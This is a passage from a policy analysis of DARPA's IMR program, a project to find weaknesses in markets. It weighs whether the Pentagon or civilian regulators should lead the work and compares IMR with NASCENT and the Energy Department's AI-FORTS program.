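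NASCENT, DARPA's research on economic statecraft, is the program most technically similar to an offensive version of IMR. In his February slides, Dewhurst proposed describing US security objectives and the behavior of economic participants in a formal language. Software could then check whether any set of permitted actions would achieve an objective. IMR's engine would search in a similar way for actions that break a market.

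Dewhurst also listed "operational applications" among the ways to test NASCENT's theory, though he wrote that the program does not aim to create policy. There is no public sign that the two programs share tools or staff. DARPA could presumably combine them, but that does not show that it plans to.

### Should the Pentagon lead this work?

DARPA's strongest qualification is its experience with formal methods. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes trials of these methods on working military systems. DARPA and the armed services jointly fund the trials, which each last about two years and measure how much time, money, and expertise the methods require. A regulator would want the same information before relying on IMR's tools.

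Regulators have less money for experiments of this kind. In 2017, the SEC's chair, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the amounts private companies spent on information technology and cybersecurity "dwarf" the money available to his agency. Each regulator also sees only part of the problem. In California, the price of natural gas helped set the price of electricity, but a program run by one regulator might have modeled only one of the two markets.

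A security agency also knows more about hostile governments than market regulators do. The Atlantic Council argues that AI is turning finance into a "contested battlespace". If that is right, regulators used to catching profiteers will need help, but they could get it from intelligence briefings without handing the research to the Pentagon.

The main argument against military leadership is that the Pentagon has a conflict of interest. It may want to exploit a weakness in a rival's market, which is not part of a market regulator's mission. Foreign investors and exchanges might also distrust rule changes that came from a partly classified military program, even if the changes were sensible.

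To check its models, IMR needs confidential order records and access to test systems. American exchanges, too, might hesitate to provide these if they didn't know who would see the results or whether they would hear about a weakness before anyone else.

Civilian agencies can also run AI security research. In 2024, the Energy Department launched the AI-FORTS program to protect energy infrastructure from AI-enabled threats and to use AI to defend it. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*, one AI-FORTS project cut the time to prepare energy-system data from about two months to a few hours. The program does not duplicate IMR because it concerns equipment and software rather than auction rules.

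The case for having DARPA build the tools is therefore stronger than the case for letting it control the findings. Regulators can order a repair, and they have no reason to leave a weakness in place for later use. DARPA could leave the findings to them by making them its transition partners and promising to report every weakness in a US market to that market's operator and regulator. It does not seem to have publicly made such a promise.

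No regulator or exchange appears to have commented publicly on IMR, and published criticism is also hard to find. DARPA's 2017 project on market weaknesses drew a little more reaction. Manoj Narang, who ran a hedge fund and took part in the project's discussions, told the Wall Street Journal that they had made him more worried about an attack. Wolf Street's blog post *Pentagon Worried about Hackers Causing Stock Market Crash* (2017) responded to the newspaper's report with scorn, accusing the Pentagon of caring about manipulation only when it makes prices fall. That complaint fits IMR less well, since the manipulators in California drove prices up.
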